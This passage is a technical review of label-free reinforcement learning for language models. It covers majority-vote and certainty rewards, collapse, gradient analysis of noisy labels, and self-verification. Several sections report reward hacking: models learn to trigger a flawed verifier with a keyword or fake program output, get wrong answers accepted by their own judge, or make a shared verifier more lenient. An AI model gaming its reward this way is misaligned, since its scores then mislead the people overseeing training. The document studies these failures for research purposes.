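To find out whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes, He and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 problems from MATH-500. Each copy saw its problem 100 times and generated eight responses each time, with average log-probability as the reward. They checked the answer from greedy decoding before and after training.

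In 22 of the 25 runs, the model stayed right or stayed wrong but became more confident. It went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. The result depended on whether the response with the highest reward was usually correct. In the two runs that improved, that response was usually correct, even though the greedy answer was wrong at first. In the run that got worse, the highest-reward response alternated between right and wrong.

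This kind of training looks like a poor way to correct errors on the problem it uses, since the net change was only one problem in 25. But it can also affect answers to other problems. The researchers trained the model on six problems for which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, using one problem per run, and then tested it on two others. Its answers to both test problems changed from wrong to right.

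The two test problems were the same two that had improved in the earlier runs, so the researchers already knew that greater certainty led the model to the right answer on both. This makes the result less surprising. The experiment shows that sharpening on one problem carries over to another, but two hand-picked problems can't show how often this helps.

### Why small training sets are safer

SRT did not collapse when it was trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. He and colleagues found similar stability with small training sets when they varied the number of problems from 32 to 16,384, training every run for 600 steps of 32 problems each. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more its accuracy fell as the pseudo-reward rose. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, none of the runs with 32 problems collapsed, while all of those with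 512 did.

Their explanation is that a small set of problems leads to local overfitting, in which the model memorises its answers without changing its general behaviour. In support, the divergence from the original model reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. But a twofold difference is small given that one model stayed stable and the other collapsed, so local overfitting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

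*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* offers a simpler explanation. With only 30 problems, the model soon agrees with itself on all of them. The votes then provide no training signal, so training effectively stops, which makes a small training set a form of early stopping. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the model disagrees with itself, so training continues to reward agreement, and a shortcut that works on every question becomes more worthwhile.

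Test-time training fits these conditions, since a benchmark or a customer's batch of questions may have only a few dozen items. He et al. compared training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 with training on DAPO, using the same batch size. The AMC run improved on both AMC and AIME 2024 and then levelled off, while the DAPO run improved and then declined, as before.

Training can remain stable even when the votes are wrong. In another test, the model trained on 32 problems on which its original vote was confidently wrong. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was right, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC had improved. A small run can therefore preserve a model's general ability while making it more certain of wrong answers to the questions it trains on. In test-time training, where those are the questions the user wants answered, better benchmark scores do little to make up for these errors.

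### Certainty rewards for programming

The experiments by Jin and colleagues extend these results from mathematics to code. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 6,753 programming problems with 16 responses each. They left out majority voting because it is hard to tell without running them whether two programs are equivalent. This is how accuracy on LiveCodeBench changed, with responses limited to 8,192 tokens:

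| Reward | Peak accuracy | Later accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 16.6% (step 30) | 13.9% (step 160) |
| Self-certainty | 15.2% (step 50) | 9.3% (step 200) |
| Average log-probability | 15.1% (step 50) | 13.9% (step 170) |
| Gap between top two tokens | 15.0% (step 40) | 13.3% (step 150) |

Self-certainty was one of the two most stable rewards in mathematics but did worst here, so stability in one domain evidently doesn't reliably predict stability in another.

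The token limit may have inflated the early gains. Responses averaged about 7,300 tokens at step 10, so many were probably cut off before they reached a program, and any reward that shortened them would have improved the scores. When the researchers doubled the limit for evaluation, the model trained with test suites was clearly ahead at step 80, scoring 17.9% against 14.7% for the best certainty reward.

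The paper is inconsistent about response length later in training. In the main results, responses shrank to between 731 and 1,049 tokens by step 100 under all four rewards. But in the appendix, with the same 16 responses per problem, responses ended up close to the 8,192-token limit under three of the rewards and were short only under self-certainty. In both accounts, the models became almost deterministic. This loss of variety also affected mathematics. With the top-two gap as the reward, the chance of solving an AIME 2024 problem at least once in 32 attempts fell from 76.7% to 60.0% between steps 80 and 105.

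Reusing data widened the gap between real and self-made rewards. More optimisation helps when the reward is correct but brings the collapse forward when it is not. Jin and colleagues made three passes over each batch of responses instead of one, and also loosened a limit on the size of the updates for the run rewarded by test suites. That run rose to 17.7%, while the run rewarded by token entropy fell to 8.3%.

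A small training set gave less protection against collapse than it had with majority voting. Training directly on the 279 problems of LiveCodeBench delayed the fall in response length until about step 70, but accuracy with self-certainty as the reward still dropped from 16% to 10%. This may be because the set is larger than the 128 problems that were safe for He's model, or because certainty rewards keep producing updates after the model has settled on an answer.

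### Delaying collapse, and the labels it takes

Accuracy rises before it falls, so a developer can stop training at the peak. The pseudo-reward doesn't show when that is, because it keeps improving afterwards. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* recommends using a small validation set with correct answers. Labels for 1% of DAPO, about 174 of its 17,398 problems, were enough to find a stopping point close to the best one for several benchmarks. The stopping rule therefore still depends on outcome labels, though only a small number.

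Another remedy is to have the original model vote once on every problem and use the results as fixed pseudo-labels. This removes the incentive to answer 1 every time, since that answer earns a reward only where the original vote was 1. In SRT's experiments, training with fixed pseudo-labels was much more stable and reached about the same accuracy, which suggests that updating the votes during training added little.

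The responses still have to be resampled during training. When He and colleagues fixed both the votes and the responses, making 1,024 updates from a single round of sampling, the majority-vote reward reached 1 and accuracy on all three benchmarks fell to zero.

Choosing easier problems also helps. SRT's researchers kept the third of DAPO on which the original model agreed with itself most, which requires no labels. Training on that third did not collapse over three passes and reached accuracy comparable to training on all of DAPO with correct answers. They also used correct answers to select the third that the original model solved most often. In that run the pseudo-reward quickly levelled off at around 0.9, so there may have been little training signal left to cause a collapse. The researchers acknowledge that a longer run could still collapse. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) filters by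 agreement during training, rewarding a majority answer only if the agreement is strong. It also uses negative labels to rule out some answers. Filtering by agreement can't catch a mistake that the model makes consistently. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* addresses such mistakes with evidence from an external tool, so the reward no longer comes from the model alone.

Certainty rewards could also serve as a warm-up before training with outcome rewards. Jin and colleagues took models from different stages of self-certainty training and trained each for another 40 steps with test suites. The model from step 50 reached 15.1% accuracy, close to the 15.4% from using test suites throughout, but the model from step 105 reached only 12.0%. They describe late checkpoints as beyond recovery, but the damage varied by reward. A model trained on token entropy for 105 steps recovered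 to 14.8%, against 15.1% from step 50. A warm-up might therefore save some test suites, though how many depends on the accuracy the model would have reached after 40 steps with test suites alone. The warm-up did not raise final accuracy above that of using test suites throughout, and it requires choosing when to switch rewards.

He and colleagues also propose using collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training on correct answers. They train the model briefly on majority votes and count the steps until it collapses. These runs used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. The paper lists the method as needing no correct answers, but it defines collapse as the step when reward accuracy drops below 1%, and computing reward accuracy requires an answer key. A sudden rise in agreement among the model's answers might serve as a substitute, but the answers would also agree if they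 were correct.

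## Why training can succeed when many self-made labels are wrong

Training a model on its own majority votes improves its accuracy on problems outside the training set, sometimes even when most of the votes are wrong. This training can't supply information the model lacks, but it can make the model more certain of its usual answer to a problem. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes, only about a third of which were right at the first step. Within 20 steps, its single-response accuracy on the hardest held-out problems rose from 18.5% to 37.4%. They also collected 16 published comparisons, ten with Qwen models, in which training without an answer key achieved 55% to 111% of the gain from outcome rewards.

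### More votes, same mistake

A vote can be wrong because the model's most frequent answer is wrong, or because a small sample happened to favour a less frequent one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these causes for questions with two possible answers. If the model is right 40% of the time, a vote among 9 responses is right 27% of the time, and a vote among 33 is right 12% of the time. Larger samples make the vote less accurate here because the right answer can win only through sampling luck. Since agreement can't show whether the model is consistently wrong, their training method addresses only sampling luck, by making more cautious updates where the vote is close. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 settings.

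Training can also succeed partly because a wrong label does not make every reward wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites figures from the method TTRL. At the start of training, only 37% of its majority labels were right, but 92% of its rewards were. Suppose 3 of 16 responses give the same wrong answer, 2 give the right answer and the other 11 each give a different wrong answer. The most common answer is wrong, but those 11 responses still correctly receive a reward of 0, so 69% of the rewards are right.

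This doesn't explain why training can succeed, though. In that group, only the three responses with the popular wrong answer have a positive advantage, while the two correct responses have the same negative advantage as the 11 scattered errors. Training on this problem therefore pushes the model towards the popular wrong answer, no matter how many of the rewards are accurate.

### One update from many problems

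Wilson and colleagues argue that training should be analysed across a whole batch of problems rather than one problem at a time. Each problem produces a *gradient*, the direction in which its rewards would move the model's parameters. The trainer adds up the gradients and applies the total to the parameters, which all the problems share, so the model's behaviour on any problem depends mostly on the other problems.

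They measured this by comparing how much a whole batch changes the model's output on a problem with how much that problem's own gradient would change it. With 64 to 128 problems in the batch, the problem's own share was between 0.09% and 0.38% for two Qwen3 models, and with 64 it was 0.83% for a small Llama model. These percentages understate the share because the measure grows with the square of the step size, so a step ten times smaller gave a change a hundred times smaller. On a linear scale, 0.38% is about 6%, which is still small.

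A wrong label therefore has little effect on the model's answers to its own problem. In the first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the 164 problems that had both right and wrong responses. The researchers estimated that the combined update still made a right answer more likely on 82% of those 76.

To describe how wrong labels affect the total, let $G_{\text{out}}$ be the update that outcome rewards would produce on the same responses and $G_{\text{mv}}$ the update from majority votes. Then

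$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{out}} + E_\perp$$

where $E_\perp$ is at right angles to $G_{\text{out}}$. The number $\beta$ is the *shrinkage*, the part of the correct step that the votes fail to deliver. The length of $E_\perp$ relative to $G_{\text{out}}$ is the *misdirection*, $R_\perp$. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, so it costs time. Misdirection sends the model somewhere else.

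Misdirection depends on how the errors add up. A hundred arrows of length 1 that point in unrelated directions have a typical total length of 10, while a hundred that point the same way have a total length of 100. In general, for $B$ vectors with mean squared length $s^2$ and average alignment $\bar\rho$ between pairs,

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\Big\|^2 = B s^2\big(1+(B-1)\bar\rho\big)$$

The length of the sum grows as $\sqrt{B}$ if the alignment is zero, and in proportion to $B$ if the alignment is positive and $B$ is well above $1/\bar\rho$. Wilson and colleagues measured an alignment of about 0.02 for outcome-reward gradients, so $1/\bar\rho$ is around 50 problems, and their batches had 256.

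Applying the formula to both the errors and the signal gives the misdirection when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong:

$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

Here $s_e$ and $\rho_e$ are the typical size and alignment of the errors, and $s_g$ and $\rho_g$ are those of the outcome-reward gradients. Suppose that 40% of the labels are wrong, errors are as large as correct gradients, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02. The misdirection is then:

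| Problems in the batch | Unrelated errors ($\rho_e = 0$) | Errors as aligned as the signal ($\rho_e = 0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 1,024 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.40 |

With unrelated errors, a large enough batch removes the misdirection at any error rate. With errors that share a direction, no batch size does.

### When only t minus f matters

The simplest case is a verifier that accepts every right answer with probability $t$ and every wrong answer with probability $f$, regardless of the problem or the wording. Let $r_i$ be 1 if response $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\tilde r_i$ be the verifier's reward. Its expected value is $f$ for a wrong answer and $t$ for a right one, or

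$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r_i] = f + (t-f)\,r_i$$

The group's mean reward has the expected value $f + (t-f)\,\bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the share of responses that are right. Subtracting it gives the expected advantage:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde A_i] = (t-f)(r_i-\bar r) = (t-f)\,A_i$$

Subtracting the mean reward cancels the constant $f$ and scales every expected advantage by $t-f$. Each problem's gradient is a sum of response gradients weighted by their advantages, so the expected update is $(t-f)$ times the outcome-reward update. If a verifier accepts 90% of right answers ($t = 0.9$) and 30% of wrong ones ($f = 0.3$), the expected update has the same direction as the outcome-reward update and 60% of its size. Individual updates also contain random noise, which averages out over a large batch. Flipping every reward with probability $\varepsilon$ makes $t = 1-\varepsilon$ and $f = \varepsilon$, so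 the factor is $1-2\varepsilon$. The result is exact for advantages that only subtract the mean, while dividing by the group's standard deviation adds another factor.

According to this rule, a verifier with $t$ above $f$ slows learning, one with $t = f$ produces no learning, and one with $t$ below $f$ makes the model worse. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) found the same three outcomes and recommends estimating $t-f$ before using more computing power. But $t-f$ doesn't fully determine the result. Gupta and Joshi report that in the paper's programming experiments, a model trained with accurate tests scored 20.8. With $t-f$ held at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when the tests mostly erred by rejecting correct programs and 14.6 when they mostly erred by accepting wrong ones. The survey also cites a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, although $t-f$ was still 0.4.

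The rule also assumes that the model can't learn to cause the errors. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract decimals with a verifier that wrongly accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, against 85.6% with a correct verifier. When the word was "python", the model learned to write fake program output with an arbitrary number in it, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. An error that is rare at first can still ruin training, because $f$ rises as the model learns to trigger it.

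Majority votes don't satisfy the assumptions either. When the majority is right on a problem, $t$ is 1 and $f$ is 0, but when it is wrong, $t$ is 0 and $f$ is positive, which reverses the signal on that problem. Whether these reversals cancel across a batch has to be measured.

### Measuring the direction

Wilson and colleagues compared updates by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The raw cosine understates the agreement between the two rewards because most of each gradient is specific to its problem. Even when both updates used the outcome reward, those from separate halves of a batch had cosines of only 0.37 to 0.84. They therefore divided the cosine between the two rewards' updates by $\sqrt{YZ}$, where $Y$ and $Z$ are the cosines between updates from the two halves under each reward. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,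 the raw cosine was 0.399, $Y$ was 0.438 and $Z$ was 0.362, so the corrected cosine was about 1.

The corrected cosine was between 0.997 and 1.013 on all five models (three Qwen and two Llama). Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1. The widest 95% interval was 0.92 to 1.07.

On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, they then scored one set of responses with many different rewards:

| Reward | Rewards that differ from the answer key | Corrected cosine |
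|---|---|---|
| Answer key, random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Answer key, flips by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Answer key, flips by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty | 23.3% | 0.975 |
| Match with one randomly chosen response | 18.9% | 0.961 |
| Self-certainty of the response | – | 0.902 |
| Length of the response | – | −0.415 |

The length-based flips reversed the rewards of the longest right responses and the shortest wrong ones, so their errors favoured short responses on every problem. They turned the training direction by more than 70 degrees, while random flips at the same error rate left it intact. Self-certainty, which also favours a particular kind of response on every problem, fell short as well.

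These results are good evidence that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. They are weaker evidence about votes that are mostly wrong, because only 7.5% of the majority-vote rewards in this comparison were wrong. The main comparison also leaves out problems on which every response was wrong, because outcome rewards produce no update on them, although majority-vote rewards do. Including all 256 problems for Qwen3-4B-Base hardly changed the corrected cosine, at 0.985, but raised the misdirection within that batch from 0.43 to 0.75.

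The shrinkage figures suggest that wrong votes do more than cancel out. At the start of training, $\beta$ was −0.055, so the votes moved the model slightly further in the correct direction than the answer key did, although nearly half of them were wrong. If the wrong votes had only cancelled out, the update should have fallen short. Popular wrong answers probably share something with right answers that both rewards reinforce, possibly their form. At the first step, the grader could find no final answer in a third of the responses, and both rewards gave those responses 0. In the run with outcome rewards, the share with a readable answer rose from 67% to 84% within eight steps. Part of the agreement between the rewards may therefore come from teaching the model to finish with an answer, which it can do without knowing the right one.

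### Repairs, and what they leave out

Some of the benefit of the training run came from a more accurate majority vote, which readable answers alone would be less likely to produce. On 134 of the hardest problems in MATH-500, the original model's 64-sample majority was wrong on 66. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, the majority was right on 13 of those 66, or 19.7%. Drawing new samples from the original model would have changed about 7% from wrong to right. Only 3 of the 68 problems with a right majority became wrong after training.

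Outcome rewards still did better. On all of MATH-500, 64-sample majority accuracy rose from 0.747 to 0.772 with majority-vote training and to 0.845 with training on the answer key. Single-response accuracy differed much less, rising by 0.237 and 0.262 respectively. Majority-vote training mostly taught the model to give its most common answer more reliably, while training with the answer key also changed which answer was most common. Doubling the batch to 512 problems did not close the gap, so too little averaging within a batch is probably not the cause.

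The errors may instead build up from step to step. Over nine steps, the error at one step had an average cosine of 0.03 with the error at another, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for outcome-reward updates. When errors are summed, an alignment of 0.03 starts to dominate after about 33 steps, and the whole run lasted only 26. If the alignment stayed that low, the accumulated error would remain small compared with the accumulated signal. For accuracy to collapse, the errors would have to become more aligned, as they do when a model learns to give the same answer to every problem. Wilson and colleagues did not follow training that far, and they trained only Qwen3-4B-Base.

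They did find that the votes should come from the current model. At step 20, labels from the original model were almost as accurate as fresh ones (33% right against 35%), but they produced only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98%, and turned it by about 25 degrees instead of 14. Earlier experiments with the method SRT had found fixed labels more stable and about as good in the end. The results are compatible if old labels slow training but also prevent the model from taking the shortcut of changing its votes to agree with itself.

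### What the model brings to training

Another explanation is based on the *model prior*, meaning what a model tends to do before reinforcement learning. If its confident answers already tend to be right, making the model more certain raises accuracy even when the training labels are poor.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Training with self-certainty as the reward collapsed in every setting. Majority voting produced lasting gains only in Qwen2.5-Math models, which had extra pre-training on mathematics. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps.

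They also replaced right answers in an answer key with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, got worse once half the labels were wrong. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost as quickly with wrong labels as with correct ones, which suggests that the model was memorising answers.

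An explanation based only on batches doesn't easily account for these results. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a corrected cosine of 0.997 in the gradient measurements, yet majority-vote training gave it no lasting benefit in the experiments by Rahman and colleagues. Agreement at the first step evidently doesn't predict the outcome of a long run. However, the long runs reused about a thousand problems many times, and Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate when problems are repeated. The Llama result therefore weakens their explanation more as a way to predict successful training than as a description of a single update.

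Training before reinforcement learning can repair the deficit. Rahman and colleagues trained a base Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning for 43,500 problems. Majority-vote training then improved the model. Training on the same text and then fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning did not help. They found that the models that benefited were more likely to give reasoning that supported their right answers. Answer keys contributed to this success. The researchers used them to keep only worked reasoning that ended in the right answer, and to select reinforcement learning problems that the model solved in some but not all of 16 attempts.

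He and colleagues measure a model's prior by the number of steps it survives before majority-vote training collapses, which they call the Model Collapse Step. They measured it for seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, using settings that speed up collapse. Three models collapsed by step 22, while the other four lasted between 112 and 195 steps. Models that lasted longer also gained more from outcome rewards, and this ranking predicted those gains better than a standard comparison of a model's results with 256 attempts and with one. Model size did not reliably predict collapse. With ordinary settings, an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model collapsed by step 40 and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by step 200. With only seven models in two clusters, though, much of the correlation could come from differences between model families.

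### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Random rewards produce the results that are hardest for any theory of label quality to explain. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which they raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards. A random reward has $t = f$, so its expected update is zero, and Wilson and colleagues confirmed that the direction of its update is unrelated to the correct one.

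Researchers disagree about the cause. Some propose that *clipping*, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability, favours tokens that were already likely. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that some runs without clipping also did well, so clipping may affect stability without being necessary for every gain. The choice of training questions also matters. Random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math when the questions were mathematical, but when it was trained on ordinary chatbot requests, it barely improved on MATH and got worse on AMC.

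Another proposed explanation is that the model had already seen the test. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs that training with random rewards leads the model to recall such memorised answers. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, the gains were marginal. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern as Qwen2.5-Math, but Llama and OLMo did not.

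This also affects the repaired majorities, since Wilson and colleagues also tested a Qwen3 model on MATH-500. They found almost no overlap between the test and their own training problems, but that check doesn't cover what the model saw in pre-training. A third run with random rewards would have shown how many of the 13 repairs depended on informative votes.

Wrong labels do make training less effective when researchers make sure they are all wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that an earlier dataset of supposedly 100% wrong labels contained correct ones. After they removed the correct labels, training on wrong labels gave results 8–10% worse than training on correct ones. This loss is modest for a training set with no correct labels, which suggests that a good part of the usual gain on mathematics doesn't depend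 on the labels.

### Asking a different model

If the danger is an error that the model repeats across problems, a second model with different habits might not reward it. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* scores a response by how predictable another model finds it. In its simplest form, the reward is the average log-probability that the second model, $\pi_\phi$, gives to the $S$ tokens of the response:

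$$r(y) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log \pi_\phi(z_s \mid x, z_{<s})$$

The main experiments use a version that rewards each token separately. The researchers trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on open-ended requests, with a model from Google's Gemma family as the verifier. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the results, and the trained models beat the original models in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons.

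Some of the gain seems to come from using a verifier that is independent of the model being trained. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model won 63% of comparisons when it served as its own verifier and 70% with the strongest Gemma verifier. A larger verifier from the Qwen family was no better than a small one. But a verifier with random weights produced a win rate of 55.8%, so part of the improvement doesn't depend on the verifier's judgement. Maximising this reward also makes the small model write more like the verifier, so some of the gain may be ordinary learning from a stronger model.

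Predictable text can be false. When asked for the capital of Australia, one trained model correctly answered Canberra, then falsely added that it was the country's largest city and lay on the northern coast. The paper reports no training results on mathematics, where false statements would be easier to count.

This reward could even make matters worse through misdirection, because a preference for one model's style applies to every problem and the resulting errors don't cancel. A second model's vote might work better, because it would be wrong only on particular problems. Either way, the two models must make different mistakes, which happens less often than one might expect. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes. The method needs no labels for its reward, but its verifier is an instruction-tuned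 model, so the method probably relies on human judgements from an earlier stage of training.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Both the batch account and the prior account imply that a vote can't correct a confident mistake on its own problem, that training on one problem can help with another, and that a reward that favours one kind of response everywhere is risky. The batch account attributes the improvement to right votes outnumbering or outweighing unrelated wrong ones in the batch, while the prior account attributes it to greater certainty, which helps wherever the model's preferred answer was already right. The labels matter less in the prior account.

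He and colleagues trained on 32 problems with almost no right votes, and scores on other problems still improved. This favours the prior account, since the few right votes could hardly have outweighed the wrong ones. But the wrong votes may have taught the model to finish its answers in a readable form, and 32 problems are too few to test averaging.

A cleaner test would hold the model and the error rate fixed and vary only how the errors are related. Researchers could use an answer key to assemble two large training sets in which, say, 40% of the majority answers are wrong. The wrong answers would come from a single recurring mistake, such as a misapplied rule, in one set and from unrelated slips in the other. If the model's confidence is equally accurate on both sets, the prior account predicts similar results, while the batch account predicts that the recurring mistake will harm training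 far more. A third set with unrelated errors and no correct majority answers would show whether training needs any correct majorities.

Wilson and colleagues have so far compared random and shared errors only by measuring gradients, without training a model on either. An experiment that trains models on both should use each problem once per run and leave unreadable responses out of the update, so that neither repetition nor formatting can explain the result. It should also include a Llama model, a random-reward control and test problems published after the models were trained.

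## Using the model's own verdicts as the reward

A majority vote or a certainty score rewards a response for being typical of the model. Checking the solution could work better, because it may expose an error in the model's most common answer. The model writes a solution, the same model or a copy of it judges the solution, and solutions that pass earn the reward. The model's judgement can also replace a majority vote. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a variant in which the model picks the pseudo-label by comparing its candidate answers.

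### Puzzles that are easy to check

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B using its own verdicts as the reward, a method that He and colleagues call RLSR. They began with Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. The judge, a frozen copy of the model, saw only the puzzle and the text inside the answer tags, so persuasive comments elsewhere in the response couldn't influence it.

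The four prompts tested for the judge ranged from a simple request to an explicit list of checks. With every prompt, the judge at first rejected nearly all wrong expressions. With three of them, the policy later began producing wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the judge's reward diverged from true accuracy. With the most explicit prompt, performance rose by about 20%, as it did when a program checked the answers.

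This is a good result for self-verification, but Simonds and colleagues still needed the program to develop the prompt. They revised the prompt repeatedly to reduce the number of wrong answers the judge accepted, and counting those requires an exact checker. Without one, a developer would have had trouble telling the one sound prompt from the three that failed, because the judge's own reward looks good in both cases.

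They then moved to integrals, which take more work to check. On a simple set, the judge accepted about 10% of wrong solutions and rejected about 10% of right ones. By the $t-f$ rule, such a judge should produce updates about 80% as large as an answer key would. The model did improve, but the share of wrong solutions that passed rose gradually during training. The judge never changed, but its error rate also depends on the solutions it receives. Some of the accepted solutions counted as wrong were actually right, but in a format that the checking software couldn't read.

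In the most ambitious run, Qwen 2.5 7B wrote practice integrals, solved them and judged the solutions. Its score on the qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a university contest, rose by 8% to 43%, compared with 42% for GPT-4o. The exam has only 20 problems, so the one-point lead means little. Progress then stopped, probably because the frozen judge had reached its limit. Simonds and colleagues suggest training the judge as well.

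### The Countdown test and its "external" reward

He and colleagues also used Countdown, with 4,000 training puzzles and 1,000 for validation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base with each model's own verdicts as the reward, and compared this with an entropy reward, the average log-probability of the response. The verdict reward gave higher validation accuracy for both models.

Reward accuracy, the share of verdicts that an exact scorer would confirm, fell around step 200, then recovered and settled above 50%. He and colleagues interpret the dip as the policy trying to exploit the verifier, and the recovery as real learning. True accuracy on the training puzzles rose throughout.

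The recovery in reward accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. The reward accuracy of a verifier that accepted every response would equal the policy's true accuracy, and so would rise as the policy improved. The smaller model finished below about 60% on the validation puzzles, so a reward accuracy somewhat above 50% could come from a very lenient verifier. The rise in true accuracy is stronger evidence, because a verifier that accepts every response provides no training signal. This verifier must therefore have kept some ability to distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones for much of the run.

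The model's own verdicts almost certainly set the rewards in the self-verification run, and the exact scoring program served only to measure the results and to reward a comparison run. The paper leaves this unclear because He and colleagues write that for computing the reward score they "use the ground truth scoring function", which, read literally, would mean that the program graded the self-verification run too. But the prompts in the appendix give the model an expression, the allowed numbers and the target, and ask it to evaluate the expression and return True or False. The paper also plots a separate "Self-Verify Reward", which it describes as the proxy reward used in training. And if the exact program had set the rewards, reward accuracy would have stayed at 100%.

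He et al. classify this reward as "external", alongside compilers and proof checkers, because it relies on checking being easier than solving. They argue that such rewards stay reliable as the model improves. That is true of a compiler, but in the Countdown test a language model did the arithmetic and gave the verdict. The reward is therefore still a pseudo-reward, even though the puzzle's rules are external.

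Their own results support this distinction. Whether Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved depended on the wording of the checking prompt, which wouldn't affect a program's verdict. The model improved with a prompt that spelled out each step and told it not to look for its own solution, but not with one adapted from RLSR. The instruction-tuned version improved with both prompts, from above 60% to over 80%.

### Two ways for the reward to rise

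A frozen judge can be fooled, but it can't become more lenient about the same answer. That protection disappears if the policy and the verifier share parameters and training updates both. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives response $y$ to problem $x$, and $v_\theta(x,y)$ the probability that it then accepts that response. The expected reward and its gradient are

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,v_\theta(x,y), \qquad \nabla J = \sum_y v_\theta\,\nabla\pi_\theta + \sum_y \pi_\theta\,\nabla v_\theta$$

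The first sum makes accepted responses more common. The second makes the verifier accept more of the responses that the model already gives.

In the earlier example, the model is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so the mean reward is 0.66. It would rise to 0.80 if the model's accuracy rose to 83%, or if accuracy stayed at 60% while the verifier came to accept 95% of right answers and 57.5% of wrong ones. The reward curve looks the same in both cases, but in the second $t-f$ has fallen from 0.6 to 0.375, so later updates carry less information about correctness.

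A standard GRPO update treats each reward as a fixed number, so it follows only the first sum. The update can still change the verifier as a side effect, because it alters the parameters the verifier uses, and nothing in the reward opposes a change towards leniency. If the trainer also rewards the verifier for giving high scores, it directly trains the verifier to be lenient.

### Soft-SVeRL: from checklist to reward

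Dash, Clavier and colleagues studied this problem at the AI company Cohere in *Soft-SVeRL* (2026). They trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions such as "write exactly three bullet points about Paris" and "do not use the word *travel*". They chose constraints that simple programs can check, so they could compare the model's verdicts with the truth. They tested the model on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with constraints of the same 25 types as in training.

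Before training, DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, usually five to eight. During training, the procedure has these steps:

1. The model writes several responses to a prompt.
2. The same model answers each checklist question about each response $J$ times.
3. An item passes if at least 75% of those answers are "yes".
4. A response that passes every item earns 1. Any other response earns $\beta s$, where $s$ is the share of items it passed and $\beta$ scales the partial credit.

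Averaging verdicts over a checklist makes the reward less noisy. If the verdicts on $K$ items are independent, the variance of their average is at most $1/(4K)$. With six items, the standard deviation is at most about 0.20, compared with up to 0.50 for a single yes-or-no verdict. The benefit shrinks if the verifier tends to make the same error on several items.

Dash and colleagues found that item-by-item questions also helped an outside verifier, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. When it judged whole responses, it accepted 47.7% of those that satisfied the rules and rejected 66.2% of the others, so $t-f$ was only 0.14. When it judged single constraints, the figures were 87.3% and 71.7%, and $t-f$ was 0.59. Part of the gap arose because whole-response verdicts also took account of content that the rules don't cover. In training with this verifier, checklists raised the IFEval score from 80.8% to 84.2%.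 With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, they made almost no difference (85.0%, against 85.6% for whole-response verdicts).

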